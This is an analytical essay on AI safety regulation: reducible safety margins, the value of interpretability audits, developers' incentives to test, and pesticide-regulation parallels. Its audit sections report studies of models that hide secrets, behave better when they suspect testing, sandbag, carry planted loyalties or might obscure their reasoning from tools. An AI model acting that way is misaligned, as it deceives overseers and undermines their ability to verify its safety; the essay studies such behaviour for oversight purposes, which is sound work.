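Problems that researchers plant in a model may be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow set of examples tends to leave odd traces. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Natural misbehavior is often caused by something in the conversation itself, so this search would find nothing unusual.

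*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested three interpretability tools on natural behavior. The researchers collected unexpected answers to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and edited the prompts to see which changes affected the answers. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

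An AI predictor then had to judge whether a particular edit would change a particular behavior. It read either the transcript alone or the transcript and the output of one internal tool. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two main models studied. This result held for predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing how the predictor used each tool. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they rarely connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output made the connection explicit in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

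All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this result. But they excluded steering, because a predictor that could intervene in the model could come close to running the experiment itself. They also studied only behavior that anyone can explain by editing a prompt. Interpretability would be most useful for behavior that can't be checked this way, but its successes there would also be the hardest to verify.

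### Interpretability in companies' own audits

Anthropic has already used evidence from inside its models in decisions about releasing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it was probably being tested, so its good behavior might have depended on that suspicion. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations linked to the suspicion and reran the tests, and misbehavior increased in some of them. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the study influenced his own approach. The study is a good template for a safety case because the final evidence is behavior. A regulator could compare the two sets of results without having to trust anyone's interpretation of the activations.

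Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this, and that other methods supported their findings. Agents did better with the tool than without it on an automated auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model.

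Karvonen and colleagues later looked at four published cases in which the tool had apparently explained a model's behavior. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The four cases didn't include the finding about test recognition, which may be harder to guess. Karvonen and colleagues also note that statements about how far to trust the tools are mostly hedged in the system cards (published safety reports) for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. That caution is appropriate, but a developer can't ask for a reduction based on a finding it isn't sure of.

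### Counting false alarms

An auditor needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a low miss rate, because one that accuses every model will catch every dangerous one but never clear a safe one. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, so nine wrong guesses didn't lower the auditor's score. In the sandbagging exercise, investigators wrongly accused honest models despite being able to examine the models' internal signals. Purely behavioral audits can also raise false alarms. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that such audits mostly missed a planted loyalty, while unmodified models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

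*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra audited medical prediction models, some with a planted flaw and some without, so the researchers could measure both missed flaws and false alarms. They hid each flaw in the software that Astra used to query the model, and checked beforehand that flawed and clean models responded in the same form, so that Astra couldn't find the flaw from a stray error message. In a secondary experiment, Astra could also see the internal weights of two neural networks. Both were clean, so this experiment could measure only false alarms.

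### Whether the tools can be trusted

The usual argument for relying on interpretability is that a deceptive model could easily fake its answers, but faking its internal calculations would be much harder. Nanda's 2025 post *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* argues that interpretability tools are still unreliable. They miss things, and researchers can't check their results against an independent record of what a model is actually thinking. A capable model might also learn to make its calculations unreadable to the tools. Above all, Nanda doubts that anyone could prove that deception is absent, since it might be in a part of the model that nobody understands.

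One reader replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another answered that, as far as they knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. The first reader's plan may be sound in principle, but it is far from anything a developer could submit to a regulator.

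The difficulty of proving absence is especially serious for a default margin, because a developer earns a reduction by showing that a problem isn't there. A positive finding is easier to use than a clean scan because it gives the company something to follow up. If concepts from bioengineering were active while a model wrote a cake recipe, the company could investigate and perhaps reproduce the problem in the model's behavior. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general, arguing that they rely too heavily on developers' failure to find problems. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case for their safety.

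Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind has become more modest in its aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that the team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward practical problems on which it could measure progress. The paper also says that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). It is referring to large models that act in complex environments and reason at length, which describes most of the models a regulator would worry about.

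Nanda's argument is about very high reliability, mainly for future systems far more capable than people, and he doesn't expect behavioral tests to achieve it either. He recommends using interpretability alongside other imperfect methods. A reducible margin suits that advice because a regulator can reduce the margin slightly for weak evidence. But the regulator has to know roughly how weak the evidence is, and nobody knows how often interpretability tools miss naturally occurring problems in frontier models.

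### What a tool would have to show

If an interpretability study earned the full ten points, the developer's final margin in the invented schedule would fall from 3.7 to 3.0, and its assumed risk from 9.3 to 7.5 in a million. To reach the required likelihood ratio of ten, a tool that raises false alarms on 10% of safe models could miss at most 9% of dangerous ones.

The developer could establish those rates with a blind audit of models that the organizers know to be dangerous or safe. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 9%, it would need to test 32 dangerous models with no misses, or 51 with one miss. To be equally confident that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, it would need to test 29 safe models with no false alarms. Samples of this size are feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues built a main set of 56 flawed models. However, those models had only 14 behaviors between them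 and all came from the same base model, so they would count as far fewer than 56 independent trials.

The dangerous models should also have passed the behavioral tests. Otherwise the tool could get an excellent score by finding only problems the developer would have found anyway. At least some of the problems should have arisen naturally, perhaps in past incidents whose causes investigators had confirmed by other means. The tool's developers shouldn't have seen any of these models while tuning it. Sheshadri and colleagues partly did this by setting aside 12 of their models for developing tools, but they also included those models' behaviors in the final results.

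No published result comes close to this standard. Until one does, a regulator could treat an interpretability study like any second study that may share the first one's main weakness, and give it a quarter of the points. That would lower the developer's margin only from 3.7 to 3.5. The developer should get even these points only if the tool finds some planted problems in a copy of the model under review, because AuditBench's results varied so much with how the researchers had trained each model. The developer would have to repeat that check for every new model, since a probe or set of features from the previous one may no longer work.

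## Which rule gives developers more reason to look for evidence?

An audit with dozens of safe and dangerous models or another eight-week laboratory trial would be expensive. A company that cares mainly about profit will pay for such evidence only if it expects the evidence to save more than it costs. The saving depends on what the law requires of a company without it.

A proof-of-danger rule requires a developer to use special safeguards only once someone has shown that its model is dangerous. A testing-duty rule does the same but also requires the developer to test the model. A proof-of-safety rule requires the safeguards until the developer has shown that the model is safe. A default margin is a graded version of the proof-of-safety rule.

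### What a test is worth to the developer

In an invented example, the safeguards cost $50 million over a model's life, a test costs $10 million, and the model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. The test is always right, and the developer has to report the result.

Under the proof-of-danger rule, an untested model costs the developer nothing. Testing costs $10 million and carries a 30% chance of having to pay for the safeguards, so it leaves the developer $25 million worse off on average. Under the proof-of-safety rule, a tested model also costs $25 million on average, but an untested one costs $50 million, so testing saves the developer an average of $25 million.

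| Rule | Cost without a test | Average cost with a test, 30% chance of danger | Average cost with a test, 90% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | $0 | $25 million | $55 million |
| Testing duty | Not allowed | $25 million | $55 million |
| Proof of safety | $50 million | $25 million | $55 million |

Under the proof-of-safety rule, a developer will skip the test and keep the safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 80%, because the test then costs more than it would save on safeguards on average. The public is still protected, so this isn't a failure of the rule. If the chance of danger is 90%, a testing duty would make the developer spend an extra $5 million on average to confirm what it already suspected.

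These are only the developer's costs. If a dangerous model without safeguards would do $1 billion of damage on average, releasing an untested model under the proof-of-danger rule costs everyone else an expected $300 million, but the developer still saves $25 million by not looking for evidence.

### Why companies choose not to know

Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that American environmental law gave companies this kind of reason not to investigate. Officials usually needed some evidence of harm before they could restrict a product, so a company that produced such evidence risked restrictions on its own products. Makers of pesticides and toxic substances also had to report unfavorable findings to the government, which made exploratory research even riskier.

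The market did little to counter this. Wagner draws on the work of the law professor Mary Lyndon, who pointed out that safety research is expensive and rarely conclusive, and that customers discount a manufacturer's claims about its own product. Bad results also hurt a manufacturer more than good results help it. If a chemical doesn't give rats cancer, it might still do some other harm, but if it does give them cancer, the manufacturer will struggle to reassure anyone.

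Lawsuits add to the problem, as Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. An injured person normally has to prove that the product caused the injury, and the manufacturer's own research may supply that proof.

In 1980, US health officials linked toxic shock syndrome to tampons and asked the manufacturers for safety research, but received almost none. The officials then ran a second study and found the cause, a bacterium, within three to four weeks. Evidence in a later lawsuit showed that Johnson & Johnson had received 150 of the more serious complaints about tampons between 1975 and 1980. The court found that, by the time of the trial, the company had not studied whether tampons were related to vaginal infection.

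Doing too little safety research sometimes hurts a company. Merrell Dow did very little on its morning-sickness drug Bendectin, which contributed to its early liability for birth defects. Later evidence suggested that the drug caused few or no birth defects, so better research might have saved the company a great deal of money.

AI developers have more reason to test than these manufacturers had. They need to measure a model's abilities to sell it, and dangerous abilities often come with useful ones. OpenAI, for example, ran the cybersecurity tests that led it to delay parts of Astra's release. But a company can measure how well a model writes software without paying for a laboratory trial with novices. Companies are therefore most likely to neglect evidence that has no commercial use.

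### Assuming the worst

Wagner's remedy is to base regulation on worst-case predictions and relax it when credible information shows that the predictions were too pessimistic. She compares this to the "penalty defaults" that Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described in a 1989 article on contract law. When a court has to fill a gap in a contract, it can deliberately choose a term that the parties wouldn't have wanted. Parties who expect this have a reason to reveal what they know and agree on something better beforehand. For example, a carrier that delivers a machine part late generally owes only the losses it could have foreseen. A mill owner who would lose a lot of money without the part has to tell the carrier in advance to be able to recover that loss, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

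A proof-of-safety rule similarly pushes companies to look for evidence if they have good reason to think their models are harmless. The regulator doesn't need to identify these companies, because they gain by coming forward. Raman and colleagues also recommend an "affirmative safety approach" to encourage AI developers to comply with risk thresholds.

California's Proposition 65 is some evidence that this can work. It requires businesses to disclose when their products or pollution contain chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects, unless they can show that the exposure is below a defined level of risk. According to Wagner, industry cooperated closely with state regulators, who published standards for 282 chemicals in less than five years on a small budget. However, a standard for a chemical stays useful for as long as anyone sells it, while an AI developer may have to repeat much of the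 work for its next model.

Wagner adds that the worst case the regulator assumes must be bad enough, because a company that could turn out to be more harmful than assumed has a reason not to find out. Suppose the default safeguards cost only $20 million, and a test that shows danger triggers the full set, which costs $50 million. With a 30% chance of danger, the test still leads to an average cost of $25 million, so the developer is better off paying the $20 million and not testing. In this example, testing saves money on average only if the default costs more than $25 million.

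This is a problem for a regulator that starts with a moderate margin to avoid burdening developers of harmless models. If good tests could raise the assumed risk above the default, as in the earlier example, where it rose from 20 to 45 in a million, the companies that expect the worst results will be the least willing to test.

### Whether developers must report bad results

With a low default, a duty to report results can also reduce testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) find that mandatory disclosure makes better use of what companies know about their products' risks, but that companies learn more under voluntary disclosure because they can keep bad news to themselves.

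Suppose the default safeguards cost $20 million. A developer that may hide a bad result pays $10 million for the test and then has a 30% chance of having to pay for the default safeguards, for an average total of $16 million. That is less than $20 million, so it tests. If it has to report the result, the average total rises to $25 million, so it doesn't test. Allowing developers to hide bad results therefore produces more evidence, but it also lets a developer release a model it knows to be dangerous, with less than half the safeguards the model needs.

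This conflict remains under partial enforcement. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that stricter enforcement generally reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. In this example, if a developer whose hidden result is exposed must pay for the full safeguards but no fine, it stops testing once the chance of exposure exceeds about 44%.

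The conflict disappears if the default is as strict as the requirements that follow a bad result. An untested model and a model that fails its test then both need $50 million of safeguards, so a developer loses nothing more by reporting the failure. A regulator with a strict default can therefore require developers to report every result without discouraging them from testing.

Lawsuits could bring the conflict back. Suppose a failed test would cost the developer another $100 million in expected liability, because plaintiffs could use the record against it. Testing would then cost $55 million on average under the proof-of-safety rule, and the developer would again prefer not to test. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes changing liability rules so that companies must disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately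 left unknown. Avoiding an obvious test would no longer protect a developer if courts treated that as harshly as running the test and finding a danger.

### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a seller may disclose everything even without a legal duty. Suppose several developers know how dangerous their models are and can prove it at no cost. If the regulator treats every silent developer as average, the developer of the safest model will disclose its evidence to get better treatment. The remaining silent developers' models are then more dangerous on average, so the developer of the next-safest model discloses too. This continues until only one developer is silent, and the regulator can infer that its model is the most dangerous. Under these conditions, a regulator would hardly need a default margin.

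Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that the argument fails when evidence is expensive. A developer that reports nothing may have bad results, or it may not have run the test. Unless the regulator can tell which, developers with bad results can pass as ones that never tested.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that if seller and buyer start out equally informed, mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers and voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation. A seller that can hide bad results has too much to gain from investigating, because it profits from good news and leaves the buyer with the loss from bad news.

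Bar-Gill and Porat consider sellers who already have some information, such as a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in a house, that there is water beneath the foundations. The homeowner could hire a surveyor, but would have to tell the buyer what the surveyor found. When the information is mainly useful for repairing damage, sellers of good houses investigate too much, to distinguish themselves from sellers of bad ones. Sellers of bad houses investigate too little, because buyers might mistake an uninspected bad house for a good one.

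AI developers also have suspicions about their models before they pay for a formal test. Suppose three-quarters of developers think there is a 10% chance that their model is dangerous, and a quarter think there is a 90% chance. The regulator knows only the average, which is 30%. Under the proof-of-safety rule, the first group tests, at an average cost of $15 million per model, and the second group doesn't, so every untested model has a 90% chance of being dangerous. If the regulator designed the default safeguards for the average model, they would be too weak to protect the public from the models that keep them.

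The regulator should therefore set the default to suit the developers that decline to test, and revise it as it learns who they are. But it should be careful about assuming that a developer has something to hide because it didn't test, if the test is too expensive for a small company or nobody knows how to run it well.

### Paying for weak tests

The example so far assumes that the test is always right. Suppose instead that it clears every safe model but also half of the dangerous ones. Under the proof-of-safety rule, the developer's chance of having to pay for the safeguards falls from 30% to 15%. Its average cost falls from $25 million to $17.5 million, so its gain from testing rises to $32.5 million. If each unprotected dangerous model does $1 billion of damage, the test's mistakes cost other people $150 million on average.

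A developer allowed to choose between two tests that cost the same will therefore prefer the one that misses more dangers. But it would want to fix a test that wrongly failed a tenth of the safe models, because those false alarms would cost it $3.5 million on average. Banks that calculated their own risk for regulators were similarly tempted to underestimate it.

Economists find related problems when sellers design their own certificates. In the model in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), sellers choose what information to provide, and simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A planner in the model can improve the information and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for certification.

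For AI, the regulator could make the credit depend on how well a test separates safe models from dangerous ones. For example, it could reduce the safeguards in proportion to how much a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous. A pass on the accurate test lowers that chance from 30% to zero, so the developer gets the full $50 million of relief. A pass on the weak test lowers it only to about 18%, so the developer gets about 41% of the relief. The developer passes the weak test 85% of the time, so it saves an average of $17.5 million, or $7.5 million after paying for the test. With the accurate test, it still gains an average of $25 million.

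This works for other tests too. Under this formula, the average relief is:

chance that the model is safe × cost of the safeguards × (pass rate of safe models − pass rate of dangerous models)

A test that everyone passes does not reduce a developer's safety margin, however much the test cost. Developers benefit as much from lowering the rate of missed dangers as from an equal cut in the rate of false alarms, so they no longer have a reason to prefer one kind of error.

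The formula is only as accurate as the pass rates used in it, and measuring the pass rate for dangerous models again requires reference models. The invented reduction schedule uses a cruder rule, a minimum likelihood ratio of ten, under which the weak test would earn no credit because its ratio is only two. That rule is easier to apply, but a developer who raised a test's ratio from two to nine would still earn no credit.

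### When to give up, and what a bad result should earn

Real testing goes on for weeks or months, and a developer can stop at any point. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this as a game between an applicant, such as a drug company, and an approver. The applicant pays for the research and wants approval whether or not the drug is good. The approver wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones. Both see the evidence as it comes in, and the applicant gives up if approval looks too unlikely to justify the cost of more research.

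The applicant gives up on research earlier than the approver would like, because the approver benefits from the research without paying for it. A very high standard makes this worse because the applicant needs more evidence to meet it. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that the approver should commit in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply, and that both sides gain from this.

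Suppose the regulator and the developer both think there is a 70% chance that a model is safe. The regulator will approve the model if that estimate reaches 95%, and the developer will give up if it falls to 40%. Rational people can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, so the two end points, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70%. The chance of approval is therefore about 55%. If the regulator lowered its standard to 93%, and this persuaded the developer not to give up until the estimate fell to 30%, the chance of approval would rise to about 63%.

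| Outcome | Approve at 95%, give up at 40% | Approve at 93%, give up at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models abandoned, per 100 models | 18 | 11 |
| Dangerous models approved, per 100 models | 2.7 | 4.4 |

In this invented example, the lower standard is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous model is less than about four times as bad as abandoning a safe one. Kaur used a ratio of 100 in an illustration for AI. At that ratio, under Henry and Ottaviani's theory, a regulator should still lower the standard somewhat, but it would start from a much stricter standard and probably lower it only slightly. A regulator worried about mass deaths would do better to make research cheaper than to accept weaker evidence.

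The regulator could also adjust the standard as evidence comes in. Henry and Ottaviani describe work by Andrew McClellan in which the best policy is to hold the standard steady while the evidence looks good enough and lower it after bad news, to persuade the applicant to continue. The standard never falls below the point at which the approver would be indifferent between approving and rejecting if it had to decide immediately. In AI regulation, this policy would be very hard to defend in public, because it would relax the requirements for the models that look most dangerous, and a developer might welcome a few poor early results.

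There are safer ways to give developers credit for careful tests that find a model dangerous. Suppose a test shows which dangerous abilities a model has, so the developer can replace $50 million of general safeguards with $40 million of targeted ones that protect the public equally well. If the model has a 90% chance of being dangerous, the average cost of testing and safeguards falls from $55 million to $46 million. That is less than the $50 million default, so the developer has a reason to test even a model it expects to fail.

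A refund could have the same effect. At a 90% chance of danger, a refund of more than half the cost, paid regardless of the result, would be enough for a developer to run the $10 million test. Such a refund could make sense if the test would also help other developers or improve the safeguards. But the regulator would have to approve the test's design beforehand. Otherwise, companies could collect money for tests that had no chance of finding anything.

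A margin expressed as a multiplier already partly rewards effort. In the earlier example where good tests found more danger than feared, the smaller multiplier left the developer with an assumed risk of 45 in a million instead of 150. But its assumed risk would have been 20 in a million if it had never tested, so the smaller multiplier alone wouldn't have made testing worthwhile.

### Racing to release

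A gain of $25 million may not matter much to a company racing its competitors. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, five extra days of testing before release would cancel the gain.

The company can avoid this by releasing the model with the default safeguards and testing it while it is on sale. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million, spread evenly over a year, and the test takes three months. The company pays $12.5 million for safeguards during the test and $10 million for the test itself, and it has a 30% chance of paying the remaining $37.5 million. Its expected cost is just under $34 million, so testing still saves it about $16 million on average.

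However, if the company replaces the model after six months, the safeguards cost only $25 million in total, while the average cost with the test is $26.25 million, so the company won't test. Short product lives could therefore remove the incentive to look for evidence that would reduce the margin, even where the default is strict. A regulator could help by accepting evidence from one model for later models when it applies to them, and by encouraging companies to start testing before release.

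If the default is a ban on release instead of a set of safeguards, each day of delay gives developers a reason to produce evidence, but above all to produce it quickly. A developer may choose a one-week test that proves little over a three-month test that proves a lot. Making credit depend on the quality of the test is therefore especially important under a ban.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that expensive research and delay can reverse the usual ranking of approval systems. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, the best system is one in which the approver commits to a standard. If research is expensive enough, it can be better to let the applicant decide when to apply and require the approver to accept or reject the application without asking for more evidence. Applicants then abandon fewer good products, and good products reach the market sooner, but more bad ones can be approved.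 This argument is serious in the case of drugs, because patients suffer while they wait. It is weaker for AI models that might help someone start an epidemic, because even a $10 million test costs little compared with the harm an epidemic would do.

### Evidence that rivals can use for free

Some evidence, such as the results of an attack on one model's safeguards, concerns only that model. Other evidence is useful to the whole industry. For example, a large trial that established how well scores on written virology tests predict success in a laboratory would help every company that uses those scores.

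Wagner notes that companies underinvest in this kind of research because their competitors can use published results without paying for them. Suppose a laboratory trial costs $60 million, and five developers each have a 70% chance of saving $50 million from the result. Each expects to save $35 million, so none will pay for the trial alone, although together they expect to save $175 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $12 million and gain a net $23 million on average.

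American pesticide law makes competitors share the cost of required safety data that also apply to their own products. An AI regulator could do the same, or it could charge every developer a fee and commission the trial itself. Without cost sharing or a fee, a reducible margin would produce plenty of evidence about individual models but too little about whether the tests are valid, which accounts for 40 of the 100 points in the invented schedule.

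Companies may also want to discredit research that helps nobody in the industry. Wagner predicts that they will spend up to what they expect to lose from its publication. Under a proof-of-danger rule, they can succeed just by creating doubt, because an uncertain regulator can't act. But doubt leaves the safeguards in place under a proof-of-safety rule, so a company has to produce convincing evidence of its own to get them reduced.

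### Bunching just below a fixed line

A fixed line creates a sudden jump in cost. If the $50 million duties begin at a score of 50 on some test, a developer whose model scores 51 would gain far more from losing two points than a developer whose model scores 70. The first developer might remove some of the model's dangerous knowledge, which would be a real improvement, or it might just put less effort into the test. Either way, the regulator would see a suspicious number of models scoring 48 or 49, a pattern economists call bunching.

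Compute thresholds encourage the same response. A company planning to train a model with 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could get below the EU's threshold by cutting the computation by about 6%, and would probably lose very little performance. Developers could also shift toward methods that the threshold doesn't cover, such as training a smaller model and letting it do more computation each time it answers a question. Wagner gives a similar example from environmental regulation, where US restrictions on air and water pollution encouraged companies to dump hazardous waste on land.

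A reducible margin gives developers credit for evidence in smaller steps, but it doesn't necessarily remove the pass/fail limit. Once the developer in the invented schedule had passed, it had no reason to pay for an interpretability study that would have lowered its assumed risk further. Developers would tend to collect just enough evidence to pass, and their assumed risks would bunch just below the limit.

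To keep developers looking for evidence, the regulator could reduce the safeguards gradually as the assumed risk falls, so that each additional study saves them some money. But the saving from any one study would be smaller, and a developer won't spend $10 million to save $5 million. Three or four substantial steps may be a better compromise than a single threshold or a continuous scale.

### When a duty to test is enough

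A fixed threshold with a testing duty can produce as much evidence as a reducible margin. With the accurate test and a 30% chance of danger, the developer tests under either rule and pays $25 million on average. It also has the same incentive to choose a weak test under both rules, since the version that misses half of the dangerous models saves it $7.5 million. Both rules need penalties because a company could avoid the $25 million by ignoring either one completely. If officials caught half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter this.

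The two rules differ mainly in how they treat doubtful evidence. Under a testing duty, a company that has run a mediocre test has arguably complied, and the regulator has to explain why the test wasn't good enough. Under a proof-of-safety rule, the company must keep its safeguards until it provides better evidence.

That difference hardly matters if the regulator can specify the test well. Wagner recommends standard testing requirements where officials can define them precisely and leave companies little room to manipulate the results. She would use worst-case defaults where companies know so much more than officials that nobody outside them can write adequate instructions. Writing test requirements can also be slow if companies dispute the details. The US Environmental Protection Agency spent more than 13 years on a rule requiring tests of how certain chemicals affect the nervous system,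 and ended up with tests of only some effects for ten chemicals.

Some AI tests are already close to the standard kind. A regulator could order every large developer to test its model's ability to attack a particular simulated network, with refusals switched off, a fixed budget and at least 50 attempts. Its own staff could repeat a sample of the runs. The EU's testing duty is less specific than this, but officials could make it more specific. For this kind of attack, a reducible margin would give developers little extra reason to look for evidence, as long as the network remained hard enough to distinguish one model from another. It would add much more where officials don't yet know which test to order, such as when a model might hide its abilities or cause harm in a way that no threat model covers.

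## What happened when chemical and nuclear regulators let data shrink a margin?

For decades, regulators in older fields have let companies reduce safety margins by providing evidence. These regulators could usually name the test they wanted, which an AI regulator cannot do. Even so, American pesticide officials eventually removed one margin in most cases, and American nuclear officials approved a new measuring instrument that later let several reactors run above their legal limits.

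### A tenfold margin for children

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 added a tenfold margin for infants and children to the usual hundredfold margin for pesticides. According to *Children and Pesticides* (2000), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the added margin generally lowers the safe dose from 1/100 to 1/1,000 of the highest dose that appeared safe in animals. For example, if 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day appears safe in rats, the safe daily dose for people falls from 0.1 to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram.

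EPA may choose a different margin only if reliable data show that children will still be safe. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko 2020) quotes that condition and reviews how EPA has applied it. Naidenko works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter pesticide limits.

Congress left EPA to decide which data were good enough. Under the agency's early guidelines, a pesticide with complete data and no worrying effects on the young got no extra factor. If data were missing, the factor was between three and ten, depending on how much was missing and how serious the possible effects were. Pesticides with both missing data and signs of special harm to the young were the most likely to get the full factor of ten.

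EPA can also remove the factor when young animals are more sensitive than adults, as long as it knows the dose at which the harm begins. It can account for a known sensitivity when it estimates the safe dose, so it needs the extra factor only for uncertainty about what nobody has measured.

GAO counted EPA's decisions twice, first in 2000 and again in 2013.

| Period | Pesticides | No extra factor | Threefold | Tenfold | More than tenfold |
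|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to March 2000 | 105 | 53% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| 1996 to 2012 | 412 | 61% | 14% | 22% | 3% |

Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont later reviewed more than 700 decisions from between 2006 and 2024. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health*, they found the tenfold factor in only 15% of them. They also found that EPA often reduced the factor when it updated a limit.

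Critics conclude that EPA has ignored what Congress wanted. The best defense of the agency, and of the manufacturers whose data it accepted, is that the evidence was often already complete. Every manufacturer of a pesticide for food crops must submit studies of pregnant rats and rabbits and a two-generation study of rats. If those studies show no special harm to the young, the law allows EPA to drop the factor. In 2000, GAO had a toxicologist check three decisions on high-risk pesticides, and the toxicologist found EPA's work thorough and its conclusions reasonable.

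That defense also means that removing the factor often rewarded companies for studies they had to do anyway, so these high removal rates aren't evidence that the margin led to new research.

### Did companies run new studies?

GAO and Naidenko counted the factors that EPA chose, not the studies that companies ran to change them, so the evidence on new research comes from individual pesticides. The clearest success involves pyrethroids, a common group of insecticides. National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* explains that EPA treats the tenfold factor as two factors of about three, one for differences in how children's bodies absorb, break down and excrete a chemical, and one for differences in how their bodies respond to it.

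EPA had required manufacturers to study how pyrethroids affect the developing nervous system. In 2009 it decided that these studies did not adequately show whether the young were more susceptible, and it let companies that hadn't yet done one cite six existing studies instead. By 2011, the agency had dropped the factor for children's response because of research on how pyrethroids affect nerves. The factor for absorption and breakdown stayed at three until EPA's *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* concluded from new data, some of it from an industry research program, that no extra factor was necessary.

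So the manufacturers obtained their reduction in two stages, with separate evidence for each uncertainty, much as a developer would under the invented AI schedule. But the test that EPA originally ordered did not resolve the question. If the agency had promised a fixed reduction for completing that test, it would have had to cut the margin based on little information.

Other manufacturers seem content to keep the factor. In 2005 EPA gave the fungicide thiophanate-methyl a threefold factor because its data were incomplete. Nine years later, the factor for long-term exposure through food was still three, because EPA still had no study of the fungicide's effects on the developing thyroid. Consumer Reports (2013) offers a possible explanation. The tenfold factor matters little for a pesticide of modest risk, because people's likely exposure is already far below the limit. For a riskier pesticide,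 the factor can threaten whole uses. In 1997, for example, EPA kept the factor for one pesticide and refused a request from Texas and other states for emergency use on cotton. A company therefore has a reason to pay for a study only when the margin restricts its sales, as the theory of incentives predicts.

Naidenko's figures also suggest that EPA now uses the factor mainly to compensate for missing data. Excluding a group of insecticides called organophosphates, EPA applied an extra factor for long-term exposure through food to 5 of 41 pesticides. For inhalation, it did so for 11 of 27, mostly because a study was missing or had not found a harmless dose.

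### A good study of the wrong question

EPA can also restore the factor after reducing or removing it. By March 2000, the agency had made decisions on 39 organophosphates, which can damage the nervous system, and had applied no extra factor to 15 of them. In 2015, after reviewing research on children's brain development, it decided to apply the tenfold factor to the whole group. Naidenko found the tenfold factor in the latest assessments of 11 of the 12 organophosphates she examined.

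The exception was chlorpyrifos. EPA applied the tenfold factor in 2016 but dropped it in 2017, citing a study by Dow AgroSciences, which made the pesticide. The study measured the dose of chlorpyrifos needed to inhibit an enzyme that nerves depend on. After repeated doses, 10% inhibition took 0.8 milligrams per kilogram a day in female pups and 1 milligram in adults, so the pups were only about 1.25 times as sensitive. EPA considered the study well designed.

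Naidenko objects that Dow had not published the study and that independent scientists had not reviewed it. A more serious problem is that the study, which looked at one enzyme in rats, does not show what dose would harm a child's developing brain. EPA had restored the factor in 2015 because it didn't know that dose. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it used a well-designed written virology exam to show that a novice couldn't make a virus in a laboratory.

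A regulator can also loosen a limit without touching the margin, by changing the harmless dose that the margin is applied to. A law that protects only the margin leaves the choice of dose open to dispute. EPA applied no extra factor to the herbicide metolachlor in 2018 or 2019, but in 2019 it proposed to calculate the limit from a 1981 rat study with a harmless dose of 26 milligrams instead of a 1989 dog study with a harmless dose of 9.7 milligrams. That change alone would raise the permitted exposure 2.7-fold.

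Outsiders have had trouble checking such decisions. Most of the eight academic and industry experts GAO interviewed for its 2013 report said some of EPA's evidence was confidential business information. EPA's own children's health office had taken no part in any of the 412 decisions.

Courts have mostly deferred to EPA, according to Watnick and Beaumont, but have sometimes required it to explain itself. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a federal appeals court threw out part of the agency's order on the insecticide dichlorvos because EPA had not explained why it left out the children's factor for some kinds of exposure. The law's phrase about reliable data gave the court much more to enforce than a vaguer duty to be "appropriately" cautious would have.

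### Dividing by 1,000, 100, 50 and 10

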